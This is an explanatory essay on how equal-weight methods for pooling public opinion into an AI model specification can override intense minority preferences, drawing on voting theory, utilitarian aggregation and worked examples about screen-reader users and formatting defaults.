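# Intense minority preferences in equal-weight methods for choosing an AI's values

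## What does it mean to pool people's values into one AI specification?

A model specification, which some companies call a constitution, is a written set of principles for how an AI model should behave. Developers train models on it and use it to judge what the models produce. Most of the people who write these documents work for the companies that build the models. A few projects have instead asked members of the public how an AI should behave and combined the answers into one specification or one trained model. These projects use equal-weight pooling, which means combining many people's answers while giving each person the same influence on the result. Elections work on the same principle, and an old complaint about them is that a large number of people who hardly care can outvote a smaller number who care a great deal.

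Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications for their AI models, though there is little independent guidance on how to write one. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing the principles they intend a model to follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

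OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published its Model Spec since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules from defaults. No user can switch off a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. A default is the model's best guess when nobody has asked for anything else, and a user who wants a different tone or format can ask for it. Anyone on the staff may propose a change, and people from several departments approve the final text. In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz remarks that few people would disagree with any of the five, and that they frequently conflict. Anyone who polls the public will have the same difficulty. Nearly everybody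 will endorse both honesty and care, but people disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, and a vote for or against each principle does not record that disagreement.

### How principles and choices reach a model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) set out the method from which AI constitutions take their name. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer using a principle picked at random from the constitution, then rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers trained the model on the final rewrites. In the next stage, the model produced two answers to each request, and an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle. Those picks were used to train a preference model, which scores answers, and the assistant then learned by trial and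 error to produce answers that score highly. The constitution held only about ten principles. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen them in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Anthropic, where they did this research, now trains its Claude models with a constitution that explains the reasons behind its principles. Claude uses the document to generate example conversations and rank possible answers, and both can become training data for later versions.

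In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, a worker reads a request and two responses and marks the better one. Developers use tens of thousands of these labels to train a single preference model, also known as a reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. They then train the assistant against the model's scores, just as in constitutional AI. Nobody has to write down a principle because the values are implicit in the labels, but Bai and colleagues point out that no one can feasibly summarise the combined effect of so many labels. Developers can also mix the two methods, as they did for the 2022 assistant, which learned harmlessness from AI judgements and helpfulness from human ones.

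Public opinion can enter through either method. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used written principles that about a thousand American adults proposed and voted on. They presented this as one route to a fair process because every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote. Their defence draws on *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it in. On that view, equal weights are attractive because they favour nobody in advance.

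Even if the public votes fairly on a specification's text, the model's behaviour also depends on how that text is interpreted, which the public didn't vote on. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Five OpenAI models, all trained to comply with the same Model Spec, gave sharply different answers to 26,295 of them, even after the researchers had removed some similar requests. Some of this variation must reflect differences between the models. But when three AI judges read the full specification and ruled on whether particular answers complied with it, any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of their disagreement came from different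 readings of the wording. A short constitution leaves even more to interpretation. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a 2023 study of whether one principle such as "do what's best for humanity" could replace a longer list, says a significant drawback of a much shorter constitution is that it leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model.

### Number, intensity and stakes

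Utilitarians state the complaint about elections most exactly. Utility measures how good an outcome is for a person, and utilitarians want to maximise total utility, the sum of everyone's gains and losses from an option. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning is similar, since a system also tries to maximise a running total, and he suspects that utilitarian theories will be easier to build into AI than other theories. The similarity is only in form, because a model that maximises a score maximises total utility only if the score already includes how much each outcome matters to each person.

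Whether an equal-weight method can take account of how strongly people feel depends on the data they supply. Ordinal data record which option a person prefers, while cardinal data also record by how much. A vote to agree or disagree with a principle is ordinal, and so is a worker's choice of the better of two responses. A rating from 0 to 100 is an attempt at cardinal data, though one person's 90 need not mean the same as another's. In practice, equal-weight methods often lose information about intensity, but they don't have to. A survey could average everyone's ratings on the same 0-to-100 scale, giving each person the same power to move the average while still letting them report how strongly they feel.

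Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The first is the number of people who hold a view. The second is intensity, or how strongly a person prefers one option to another. The third is stakes, or how much the decision affects a person's interests, whether or not they feel strongly about it. Intensity and stakes can differ because people can want what is bad for them or be indifferent to something that will hurt them. This distinction follows the one Gabriel draws between aligning AI with people's preferences and aligning it with their interests.

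Suppose a developer asks 100 users whether an assistant should, by default, fill its answers with icons, tables and small diagrams made of punctuation marks. Ninety-five are sighted and find this slightly nicer to look at. Five are blind and use a screen reader, software that reads text aloud. It reads a diagram as a long string of slashes and dashes, and a badly made table as a series of numbers with nothing to show what each one measures. The count is 95 to 5 in favor of the formatting, but the five have more at stake, because the majority gets slightly nicer-looking answers while the five can't use some answers at all, perhaps including one about the dose of a medicine.

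How strongly people feel about a choice may not match their stakes in it, meaning how much it affects them. Suppose a blind user has met so much unusable software that she expects nothing better, and she marks "slightly disagree", while a sighted user detests plain text and would campaign against it. He would rank above her in a survey of feeling but below her in a survey of consequences. Whether a utilitarian should add up intensity or stakes depends on what utility measures. Intensity is the right quantity if utility is the satisfaction of preferences, but if it is wellbeing, the right quantity is stakes, and strength of feeling is only a clue to them, and a poor one in her case.

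How much a minority loses also depends on whether users can override the rule. Formatting is a default in OpenAI's scheme, so the five can ask for plain text, and their only remaining loss is the effort of finding out that they can ask and then asking. They couldn't opt out of a hard rule that served them equally badly.

### Three senses of majority tyranny

People often call what happens to those five users a "tyranny of the majority", a phrase older than any theory of voting by intensity. According to the Wikipedia article *Tyranny of the majority*, the phrase is usually attributed to Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, though John Adams used it earlier, in 1788. Tocqueville compared a majority to an individual whose interests run against those of another individual, the minority. Since everyone accepts that one all-powerful man may abuse his power, he saw no reason to trust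 many men with it: "Have men, by gathering together, changed character?" He worried especially that the minority had nowhere to appeal, since in the America he described the legislature, the police and the jury all answered to the same majority. John Stuart Mill, influenced by Tocqueville, spread the phrase further in *On Liberty* (1859) and extended the worry from laws to the pressure of prevailing opinion. Critics of this diagnosis include Mancur Olson, who thought that narrow, well-organised minorities were more likely to get their way at the expense of everyone else.

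Tocqueville's complaint about the "tyranny of the majority" differs from the utilitarian one, which adds up gains and losses, and treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion. The phrase covers at least three wrongs. A majority decision may lower total utility, because the losers lose more than the winners gain. It may be one of a long series in which the same group loses every time. Or it may violate someone's rights. James Madison combined two of these in 1787 when he warned that a majority faction could sacrifice "both the public good and the rights of other citizens".

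Each of these can occur without the others. The vote on formatting lowers total utility if the five lose more between them than the ninety-five gain, but it need not violate any right, and the losers may be different people on the next question. Now suppose that speakers of a small language are outnumbered on spelling, date formats, public holidays and every other default. If the majority gains slightly more in total than the minority loses each time, every decision raises total utility, but the same people always lose. Or suppose that most users would enjoy a model that reveals the home addresses of people they dislike. With enough users, each a little entertained, total utility could rise. Many people would still think the model's behavior wrong, because rights, as Gabriel describes them, are claims by individuals against collectives that resist aggregation. On that view, no quantity of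 small pleasures cancels them.

The political theorist Robert Dahl doubted that majority tyranny poses any real dilemma for supporters of democracy. He argued that a majority that strips a minority of its basic political rights destroys the process that gave it authority, so democracy already contains the limit its critics want to add. This is a good answer when the right to take part is at stake, but it doesn't help people who took part fully and lost on a matter that meant far more to them than to the winners.

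The utilitarian objection to equal votes is about those people, but it concerns only the loss of total utility. The implied remedy, counting strength of preference, may leave the other two wrongs in place. It could even make them worse, since a majority can also have strong preferences, and counting their strength would add to its advantage. The objection also doesn't apply to every equal vote, because whether a particular vote lowers total utility depends on who cares and how much.

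The objection needs more care when applied to AI than to an election, because no single ballot decides how a model behaves. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) find collective decisions throughout the building of a system: whether to build it at all, which data to collect, how to settle disagreements between data labellers, and what goal to train towards. They add that different people's preferences may deserve different weight at different points, and that the public should have a say in setting those weights.

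The pooling projects follow a shorter chain of steps. Someone frames a question, and people answer it in whatever form the question allows. A formula combines the answers, and the result becomes a list of principles or a reward model. The assistant trains on that, then applies what it has learned to requests that nobody foresaw. Strength of feeling can be lost at any of these steps. If the form only lets people answer "agree", no later calculation can recover from that answer whether a person was mildly pleased or desperate.

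## When does one person, one vote fail to maximise total utility?

Suppose 100 people vote on a rule for an AI assistant. Eighty of them would each gain 1 unit of utility from the rule, and twenty would each lose 6. If everyone votes in their own interest, the rule passes by 80 to 20. The majority gains 80 units and the minority loses 120, so total utility falls by 40. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) and *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) both criticise equal votes for allowing outcomes like this one.

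If each of the twenty lost 600 units instead of 6, the count would still be 80 to 20, but total utility would fall by 11,920. Researchers who study voting rules measure this failure by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) point out in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* that this ratio has no upper limit without further assumptions, but they derive limits on it for elections that reweight voters by their stakes.

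Sums like these assume that a unit of utility means the same for everyone, so anyone who rejects comparisons of utility between people can't state the objection. They also assume that people vote in line with their interests. Economists who write on this subject mostly treat intensity and stakes as one quantity, because in their models a person's preference reflects the utility at issue. Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish the two and base power on stakes, so feeling strongly about a question is not enough to entitle someone to more power over it.

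### Weighting votes by stakes

Give each person i a vote xᵢ, which is +1 for the rule and −1 against it, and a stake sᵢ, the size of what they would gain or lose. The rule then changes that person's utility by sᵢxᵢ, and the change in total utility is

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

The rule raises total utility exactly when this sum is positive. The sum also equals the votes for the rule minus the votes against it when each person's ballot counts sᵢ times. A utilitarian who wants the vote to maximise total utility should therefore weight ballots in proportion to stakes. Only the proportions matter, since doubling every weight leaves the winner unchanged. In the example, the weighted count is 80 for the rule and 120 against, while an ordinary count, which sets every weight to 1, gives 80 for and 20 against.

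The two counts sometimes agree. If each of the twenty lost 5, the rule would lower total utility by 20. At a loss of 4 each, the gains and losses cancel because there are four winners for every loser. At 3, the rule raises the total by 20, so the majority is right. In general, an ordinary majority vote fails to maximise total utility when the ratio of the losers' average stake to the winners' is greater than the ratio of winners to losers. In a 60 to 40 vote, this happens once the losers have more than one and a half times as much at stake. In the 95 to 5 vote on formatting, each blind user would have to lose more than 19 times what each sighted user gains. A misread dose of medicine could easily be that harmful, but mild annoyance probably wouldn't be.

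One person, one vote can still maximise total utility when stakes vary a good deal within each side. If ten of the twenty lost 7 each and the other ten hardly noticed the rule, the losses would total about 70, and the majority would be right to pass it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that there is still reason to hold a vote when the stakes are already known, because stakes show how much a decision matters to each person but not which option is better for them. For example, a developer may know that table layout matters far more to people who use screen readers than to anyone else, but still have to ask them which layout they want.

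With three or more options, the weights have to change from one pair of options to the next. Take three people who get these utilities from options A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cy | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 4 |

By ordinary majority A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group has no consistent ranking. If each vote is instead weighted by the difference in utility between the two options for that voter, Ann's vote counts 9 times between A and B but only once between B and C. A then beats B by 10 to 2, A beats C by 10 to 3, and C beats B by 3 to 2, which matches the order of total utility. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that votes weighted this way always rank the options by total utility. Their theorem also covers sums that give extra weight to gains for the worst-off. They admit that measuring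 stakes separately for every pair of options would be tedious, and offer the principle as a guide rather than a formula to apply exactly.

### When nobody can observe the stakes

The organiser of a vote usually can't see how much each voter has at stake, so the best available aim is to maximise expected total utility. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, each ballot should be weighted by the voter's expected stake, given what the organiser knows. If nothing the organiser knows distinguishes one voter from another, and expected intensity is the same on both sides, every ballot gets the same weight and simple majority is the best rule, even if voters' actual stakes differ.

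An organiser who can't tell voters apart may still know that opponents of a certain kind of proposal tend to lose more than its supporters gain. Equal votes can still work in that case, with a higher threshold for passing. For voters who are alike in advance, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, give the best threshold as a share of the electorate. It is an opponent's expected loss divided by the sum of that loss and a supporter's expected gain. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 6, the threshold is six sevenths, so a proposal needs 86 votes out of 100, and 80 are not enough. With a loss of 4, it is exactly 80%, the same point at which the example flips. With a loss of 1, it is one half.

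A high threshold can reduce total utility when each loser loses no more than each winner gains. The 86-vote threshold would also block a rule from which eighty people gain 1 and twenty lose 1, and the group would forgo 60 units of utility. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, make a similar point about a two-thirds rule in a very large group. For example, if each person independently supports a proposal with probability 0.6, the proposal almost never reaches two thirds, so each person gets their way only about 40% of the time.

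An equal vote can still partly reflect the intensity of preferences if people with less at stake are less likely to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a minority of 40% with high stakes and a majority of 60% with low ones. If more than a third of the majority don't bother to vote and the whole minority does, the minority wins, as it would under stake-weighted voting. In the 80/20 example, more than sixty of the eighty would have to stay at home, so differences in turnout are a weak safeguard for a small minority.

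### The Rae-Taylor-Fleurbaey theorem

Economists have a general theorem behind these results. Rae and Taylor each published work in 1969 on what simple majority rule maximises, and Fleurbaey extended the result to weighted votes in 2008. It concerns what Nakada and colleagues call responsiveness, the probability that the group's decision agrees with a given person's choice. Give each person a weight, and multiply each person's responsiveness by it. A voting rule maximises the sum of these products if and only if it is the majority rule that uses the same weights. (The "only if" half needs every combination of votes to have some chance of occurring.)

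For any set of ballots, choosing the side with more total weight satisfies the most voters, counted by weight. A rule that always chooses that side therefore also does best on average, however likely each set of ballots is. When weights are equal, that rule is simple majority, so simple majority maximises voters' average chance of getting their way. In the 80/20 vote, it satisfies eighty people, and no other decision could satisfy more.

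The theorem leaves the choice of weights open. Fleurbaey makes each person's weight proportional to their utility, so the weighted sum equals total expected utility and the theorem becomes a result about utility. This version covers a choice between two options, and each person must gain as much from a favourable decision as they would lose from an unfavourable one. It doesn't assume that people's preferences are independent, but it does assume that the right weights are already known. It therefore can't justify equal votes for a group in which some people predictably have more at stake.

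Nakada and colleagues give a separate argument for simple majority that doesn't require knowing any probabilities. They call a rule robust if, however people's preferences are distributed, at least one person gets their way more than half the time. Only weighted majority rules without ties are robust, and among rules that treat everyone alike, only simple majority with an odd number of voters is. The guarantee is modest, because it rules out a method that usually goes against everybody but still allows one that usually goes against a particular group.

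### The price of equal votes

Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, calculates how much utility a group loses by keeping equal votes when stakes differ. The group chooses between two options, A and B. Each person's strength of preference is a random number, independent of everyone else's. The organiser can't see these numbers but knows how likely each person is to favour A, and how strongly they can be expected to feel if they favour A or if they favour B. Azrieli compares the best rule of any kind, which is a vote weighted by expected stakes, with the best rule that depends only on how many people vote for each option. The price in the title is the fraction of expected total utility that the group loses by using the second rule.

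In a group of three, the utility lost by giving everyone an equal vote depends on how their stakes are divided. Suppose each person is equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others, and gets utility equal to their stake if they get their way and zero if they don't. Under majority rule, each person gets their way three times in four, so if the stakes add up to 6, expected total utility is 4.5 however they are divided. When each person has a stake of 2, no rule does better. When the stakes are 4, 1 and 1, the best rule lets the first person decide alone, because her stake outweighs the other two combined. She always gets her 4 units and the others get their way half the time, so the expected total is 5. Majority rule therefore loses 10% of the achievable utility. This loss approaches 25% as her stake approaches the full 6.

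Azrieli proves that, for groups of any size, the loss in total utility from equal weights grows as the stakes become more unequal, provided that everyone has the same probability of favouring A and cares equally whichever side they are on. The loss is also largest when that probability is one half, and it shrinks as lopsided votes become more likely, because a lopsided vote usually has the same result under any weights. If each of the three people had a 90% chance of favouring A, the loss for stakes of 4, 1 and 1 would drop from 10% to about 3%.

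The worst case is a large group in which one person cares and everyone else is nearly indifferent. An ordinary vote gives that person little better than an even chance of getting their way, whereas the rule that maximises total utility would always side with them. In the published version of *The price of 'one person, one vote'* (Azrieli, 2018), the share of utility lost in this case therefore approaches 50%. The 2015 draft put it near 100%, because it counted a defeat as negative utility instead of zero. These percentages depend on where one sets the zero, and they are more useful for comparing situations than for estimating harm.

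The model fits intense minorities less well than it seems to. The reassuring result about landslides doesn't apply to the 80/20 example, because the people who object care more than the people who approve, and Azrieli notes that the result fails when intensity depends on which side a person takes. A minority may also have different odds of favouring an option, as blind and sighted users surely do with diagrams made of punctuation marks. When those probabilities differ, making stakes more equal can increase the utility lost by weighting votes equally. It reliably reduces that loss only among people who share the same probability. Azrieli also interprets intensity as willingness to pay, and a rich person may pay more than a poor one to avoid the same harm.

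A voting rule can treat everyone alike and still take intensity into account. Azrieli and colleagues show this with three people, two of whom are about equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from a proposal, while the third is about equally likely to gain or lose 1. Suppose the rule may not depend on who casts which ballot. The best rule based on counting votes then requires unanimity, because if only two people are in favour, there is nearly a two-thirds chance that the one opposed stands to lose 100. Expected total utility is about 2.6. A rule that uses reported intensities can also pass the proposal when two people report a gain of 10 and one reports a loss of 1, which raises the expected total to about 5. This rule applies the same formula to every report, so it is as impartial as a vote count. It gives people no reason to lie if everyone else is honest, but only because its designer knows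 the distribution of each person's preferences in advance. With two voters, no such rule can do better than counting votes.

### Do gains and losses even out?

A common reply to the utilitarian objection is that people vote many times, and a person who loses badly today may win just as much tomorrow. In the 2018 paper, Azrieli states this idea precisely and credits it to an anonymous referee: equal votes are optimal if one rule must serve for many decisions and nobody systematically has higher stakes than others.

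Suppose that half of all proposals are like the 80/20 example, and that in the other half the eighty gain 6 each and the twenty lose 1 each. Passing a proposal of the first kind lowers total utility by 40, and passing one of the second kind raises it by 460. Someone who sees only the count of 80 to 20 can't tell them apart and should pass both, for an average gain of 210 per proposal. No other way of counting the same ballots would do better. The group still loses 40 on each proposal of the first kind, and preventing that loss would require information about intensity.

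People who say that things even out often mean that each person will win often enough to make up for their defeats. Whether that happens depends on who loses and how much they lose. For example, in five votes of 80 to 20 where every winner gains 1, the minority could rotate so that each person loses exactly once, or the same twenty people could lose every time.

| Loss per defeat | Rotating minority | Same twenty lose | Change in total utility |
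|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Everyone gains 1 | Eighty gain 5 each, twenty lose 15 each | +100 |
| 6 | Everyone loses 2 | Eighty gain 5 each, twenty lose 30 each | −200 |

With a loss of 3 and a rotating minority, the reply works because everyone ends up ahead. With a loss of 6, it fails even when the burden is shared equally, because each defeat takes away more utility than four victories add. If the same people always lose, their losses never even out, whether each loss is 3 or 6. Total utility is the same whether the minority rotates or stays the same. A permanent minority that loses 3 each time, such as speakers of a small language who are outvoted on every default, can therefore complain of repeated defeat but not of a fall in total utility, unless each further defeat hurts more than the last.

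Real minorities don't take turns so evenly. If a new random fifth of people loses each vote, and each defeat lowers a person's utility by 3, about 9% of people will still be worse off after 100 votes, but hardly anyone will be after 1,000. The reply is therefore strongest for a long run of unrelated issues. Nitzan and Nitzan's *Balancing Democracy* quotes an earlier paper by Baharad and Nitzan that distinguishes a majority's power to decide each issue from tyranny by a permanent majority. Baharad and Nitzan consider the first less menacing because the power doesn't stay with one group, but warn that both leave many losers who may become deeply alienated.

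One proposed remedy is to give more weight in the next vote to people who lost the last one. Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026), in *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, analyse a committee that votes on two unrelated projects. Everyone has one vote on the first project. On the second, those who lost the first vote keep a full vote, while each winner's vote has a weight between 0 and 1. With 21 voters, a first-round loser has a 0.412 chance of losing again under equal weights and a 0.377 chance if the winners get no second vote. With 101 voters, the chance falls only from 0.460 to 0.444.

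If committee members care only about their own payoffs, however, equal weights already maximise total utility. Lowering the winners' weights slightly, to no less than about 0.86 in a committee of 21, leaves the total unchanged. This fits the rule about expected stakes, because Biard and colleagues draw each person's payoff from the second project independently of the first, so losing in the first round is no evidence that someone will care more in the second.

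The scheme also rewards insincere voting, since a member of the majority can vote against a project that is sure to pass and so keep a full vote for the next one. In a committee of 21 where four people oppose the first project, Biard and colleagues' model has an equilibrium in which eleven supporters vote for it and the other six vote against it, even though they want it. Cutting the winners' second-round weight can still raise total utility if people have a strong enough dislike of seeing others lose twice.

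Biard and colleagues worry about divisions that persist from one issue to the next, but payoffs in their model are independent, so it contains no permanent minority. The 80/20 example gives a rough idea of what would happen with one. Suppose the same eighty and twenty face each other again in the second round and everyone votes sincerely. The twenty now win whenever α is below one quarter, because the eighty votes then have a combined weight of less than twenty. If the twenty again stand to lose 6 each, their extra weight prevents a fall of 40 in total utility. But if they stand to lose only 3 each, it blocks a rule that would have raised the total by 20.

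## Should strong preferences get more weight?

The vote in which eighty people each gain 1 unit of utility and twenty each lose 6 counts as a failure only because of those numbers, which somebody has to supply. A person's choices show what she prefers, and even how strongly she prefers one thing to another, but choices alone don't show whether she cares more than her neighbour does. Even if somebody made that comparison, people could still dispute whether caring more should bring more influence.

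### What choices can reveal

Suppose Dana and Eli share an AI assistant and have to settle on one format for its answers.

| Utility | Plain text | Tables | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Eli | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Eli, multiplied by 10 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| New total | 10 | 45 | 80 |

Eli's numbers contain some information about intensity. He is indifferent between getting tables for certain and a coin toss between diagrams and plain text, so tables lie halfway between the other two on his scale. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, there is a utility scale on which that person always chooses the gamble with the highest average utility.

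Multiplying all of Eli's utilities by 10 doesn't change any of those choices. He still prefers diagrams to tables and tables to plain text, and he is still indifferent to the coin toss, because 40 is half of 80. But the total, which used to favour plain text, now favours diagrams by a wide margin. Adding 100 to each of his utilities wouldn't change his choices either. Choices therefore determine a person's utilities except for their scale (the size of the unit) and starting point (the position of zero). Dana's and Eli's choices can't show which version of his numbers belongs in the sum.

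Comparing whole groups raises the same difficulty. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, describe two groups of equal size facing a choice between two options. With 100 people in each, 90 of the first group and 30 of the second favour a proposal. If everyone gains or loses 1, the proposal raises total utility by 40. If members of the second group gain or lose 3 instead, it lowers the total by 40. Everyone would make the same choice in both cases, so whoever adds up the utilities has to pick the scale.

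They suggest avoiding the comparison by choosing at random, with each option's probability equal to the average share of people who choose it. The proposal in their example would pass 60% of the time. This method always secures some minimum fraction of the achievable utility, whatever the true intensities are, while a sum on the wrong scale can do arbitrarily badly. But it gives a minority of one fifth only weak protection, since the rule that leaves twenty people worse off by 6 each would still pass 80% of the time.

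People compare each other's gains and losses in daily life, and some comparisons seem easy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who avoids a little inconvenience by not wearing a mask and so makes another person severely ill. Hardly anyone would doubt that the person who falls ill has more at stake. But this is a judgement about what matters in a life, and it needs a justification that utility theory alone doesn't provide.

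*Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) lists four proposals for putting everyone on a common scale. One treats the smallest difference a person can notice as the same unit for everybody. Another takes answers to happiness surveys at face value. A third asks people to imagine living other people's lives with those people's tastes. The fourth, normalisation, sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. Critics of normalisation point out that it treats a gamble over a dollar as equally important to a rich person and a poor one, and that adding a new option can change the ranking of the old ones.

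Normalisation removes more or less intensity depending on which outcomes mark the ends of the scale. If they are the two options on the ballot, everyone in the 80/20 vote gains or loses 1, and the sum is an ordinary head count. If they are the best and worst things that could happen in a life, a slightly prettier answer makes a tiny difference on the scale, while a misread dose of medicine makes a large one. Fleurbaey and Zuber prefer to match people's scales at the poverty line, so that a little extra income there counts the same for everyone. They defend this as fair and don't claim that it measures how much people care.

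### Harsanyi's theorem and its weights

The economist John Harsanyi tried to justify adding up utilities from premises that don't mention addition. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the premises of his aggregation theorem, which dates from 1955. Each person's ranking of gambles must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so must the overall ranking, which orders gambles from better to worse for the group. And if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it must be better overall. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking then has to follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

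U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't specify the weights. A weight of 1 on Eli's original utilities gives the same ranking as a weight of one tenth on those utilities multiplied by ten, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the utility scales are fixed. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being any member of society, and argued that this observer would choose whatever gave the highest average utility. John Rawls, who used a similar thought experiment, thought people in that position would instead protect themselves against the worst outcome.

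The premises are also open to doubt. If two patients have equal claims to a single dose of medicine, many people think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the dose to one of them outright. A weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both outright gifts, because the toss is worth only the average of the two. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond made a similar argument against requiring the overall ranking to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

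Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected instead that utilities taken from gambles may not measure wellbeing. Suppose Fay would rather have tables for certain than toss a coin for diagrams or plain text. Her utility for tables is then more than halfway from plain text to diagrams, but perhaps she only dislikes risk, and tables do her no more than half as much good as diagrams. If utility and wellbeing can differ in this way, Harsanyi's sum isn't a sum of wellbeing, and his theorem isn't a defence of utilitarianism. Weymark (2005) argues in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to adopt Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who worked on utilitarian lines made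 little effort to answer it.

Greaves answers it by arguing that phrases such as "half as much good" had no exact meaning before decision theory, so there was no precise quantity of wellbeing for Harsanyi to confuse with something else. He proposed a way to make a vague word exact, then asked whether utilitarianism was true in that sense. This seems a reasonable defence, but it concerns the spacing of outcomes on one person's scale. Greaves sets aside the comparison between people, which a vote between Dana and Eli depends on.

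### Dahl's intensity problem

Political scientists have debated how to treat strong minority preferences without having a unit for measuring their strength. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl considered a bare majority that slightly prefers one policy and a bare minority that very strongly prefers another. He wrote that someone who accepts majority rule when both sides feel equally strongly might find it intolerable in this case, and he doubted that anybody would defend it in every case. According to a summary of the book on adambrown.info, he thought that constitutional rules can't solve the problem, and that neither judicial review nor equal representation of the states in the US Senate does so. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they care more.

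Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, begin with two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of them have mild preferences. Mr Smith, who is tired and has listened to chamber music all afternoon, very strongly wants them just to sit and talk. According to Kendall and Carey, some theorists find this case easy because they think letting him have his way is both fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

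Kendall and Carey doubt that reasoning about fairness at dinner carries over to politics. They criticise Dahl for giving no ethical reason to abandon majority rule when feelings are unequal, and they reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail "just because they are intense". They would heed such preferences because a government needs people's cooperation and gets less of it when it overrides strong feelings. They think a political system can at most help each side foresee how the other will react. They doubt that polls measure intensity well enough to help with this, even when people can answer "strongly" or "mildly".

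Kendall and Carey's own example shows the weakness of an argument from cooperation. Senator John C. Calhoun warned in 1850 that agitation over slavery would break up the Union, and they give the American system a probable "A+" for letting each side see what was coming. But Calhoun was warning about how slaveholders would react. Enslaved people had more at stake than anyone else, and they had no vote. A government that weighs intensity in order to keep the peace will favour people whose anger is dangerous, however much or little they have at stake.

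Voters in an election can show strong feelings in ways other than voting. In the model in Hill's *Frustrated Majorities* (2022), they do this through actions that take time or money, such as writing to candidates or donating to campaigns. Candidates weigh these signals against how many voters hold each view, and sometimes side with an intense minority. This can happen without constitutional protection for minorities and without lobbying that distorts public opinion. A one-off ballot doesn't let voters show strong feelings this way, because there is no candidate to lobby beforehand.

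### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes, which they define by the effect on a person's flourishing, so anger or other strong feeling alone earns no extra power. They think many institutions already roughly follow this principle: towns decide local matters, shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares, and individuals decide alone what to think and where to live. Equal votes in a national election also fit the principle if citizens have about equal stakes.

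Besides the theorem about total utility, they appeal to autonomy. They argue that a person has more control over her life if she has more power over the decisions that affect it most and less over those that hardly affect her. They distinguish their view from John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They argue that expertise may help someone persuade others but doesn't give her a right to represent their interests.

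An organiser who follows the principle needs a view of what is good for people. Brighouse and Fleurbaey take theirs from a theory of justice, which can give extra weight to gains for the worst-off. They admit that it is hard to deal with people who have adapted to bad conditions, such as women who support decisions that confirm their own subordination. A blind user who marks "slightly disagree" because she expects nothing better from software is a milder case. Her answer understates her stakes, but an organiser who corrects it replaces her judgement with their own.

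Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, compare three ways of weighting votes, starting from the idea that people should have a say in whatever affects their interests. They imagine three people and three decisions. Each decision matters immensely to one person, who wants it to pass, and hardly at all to the other two, who vote against it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by how much the decision affects each voter, all three pass, and each person gets the outcome they want on the decision that matters most to them. Angell and Huseby favour this scheme, and would not adjust a person's weight for their power over other decisions.

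Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they like. The outcome in the example would be the same if each person saved nearly all their power for the decision that mattered to them. The schemes differ when someone has a great deal at stake in all three decisions, because she has to divide the same total among them. A practical advantage of equal totals is that each person only has to rank their own priorities, and nobody has to decide whether one person cares more than another.

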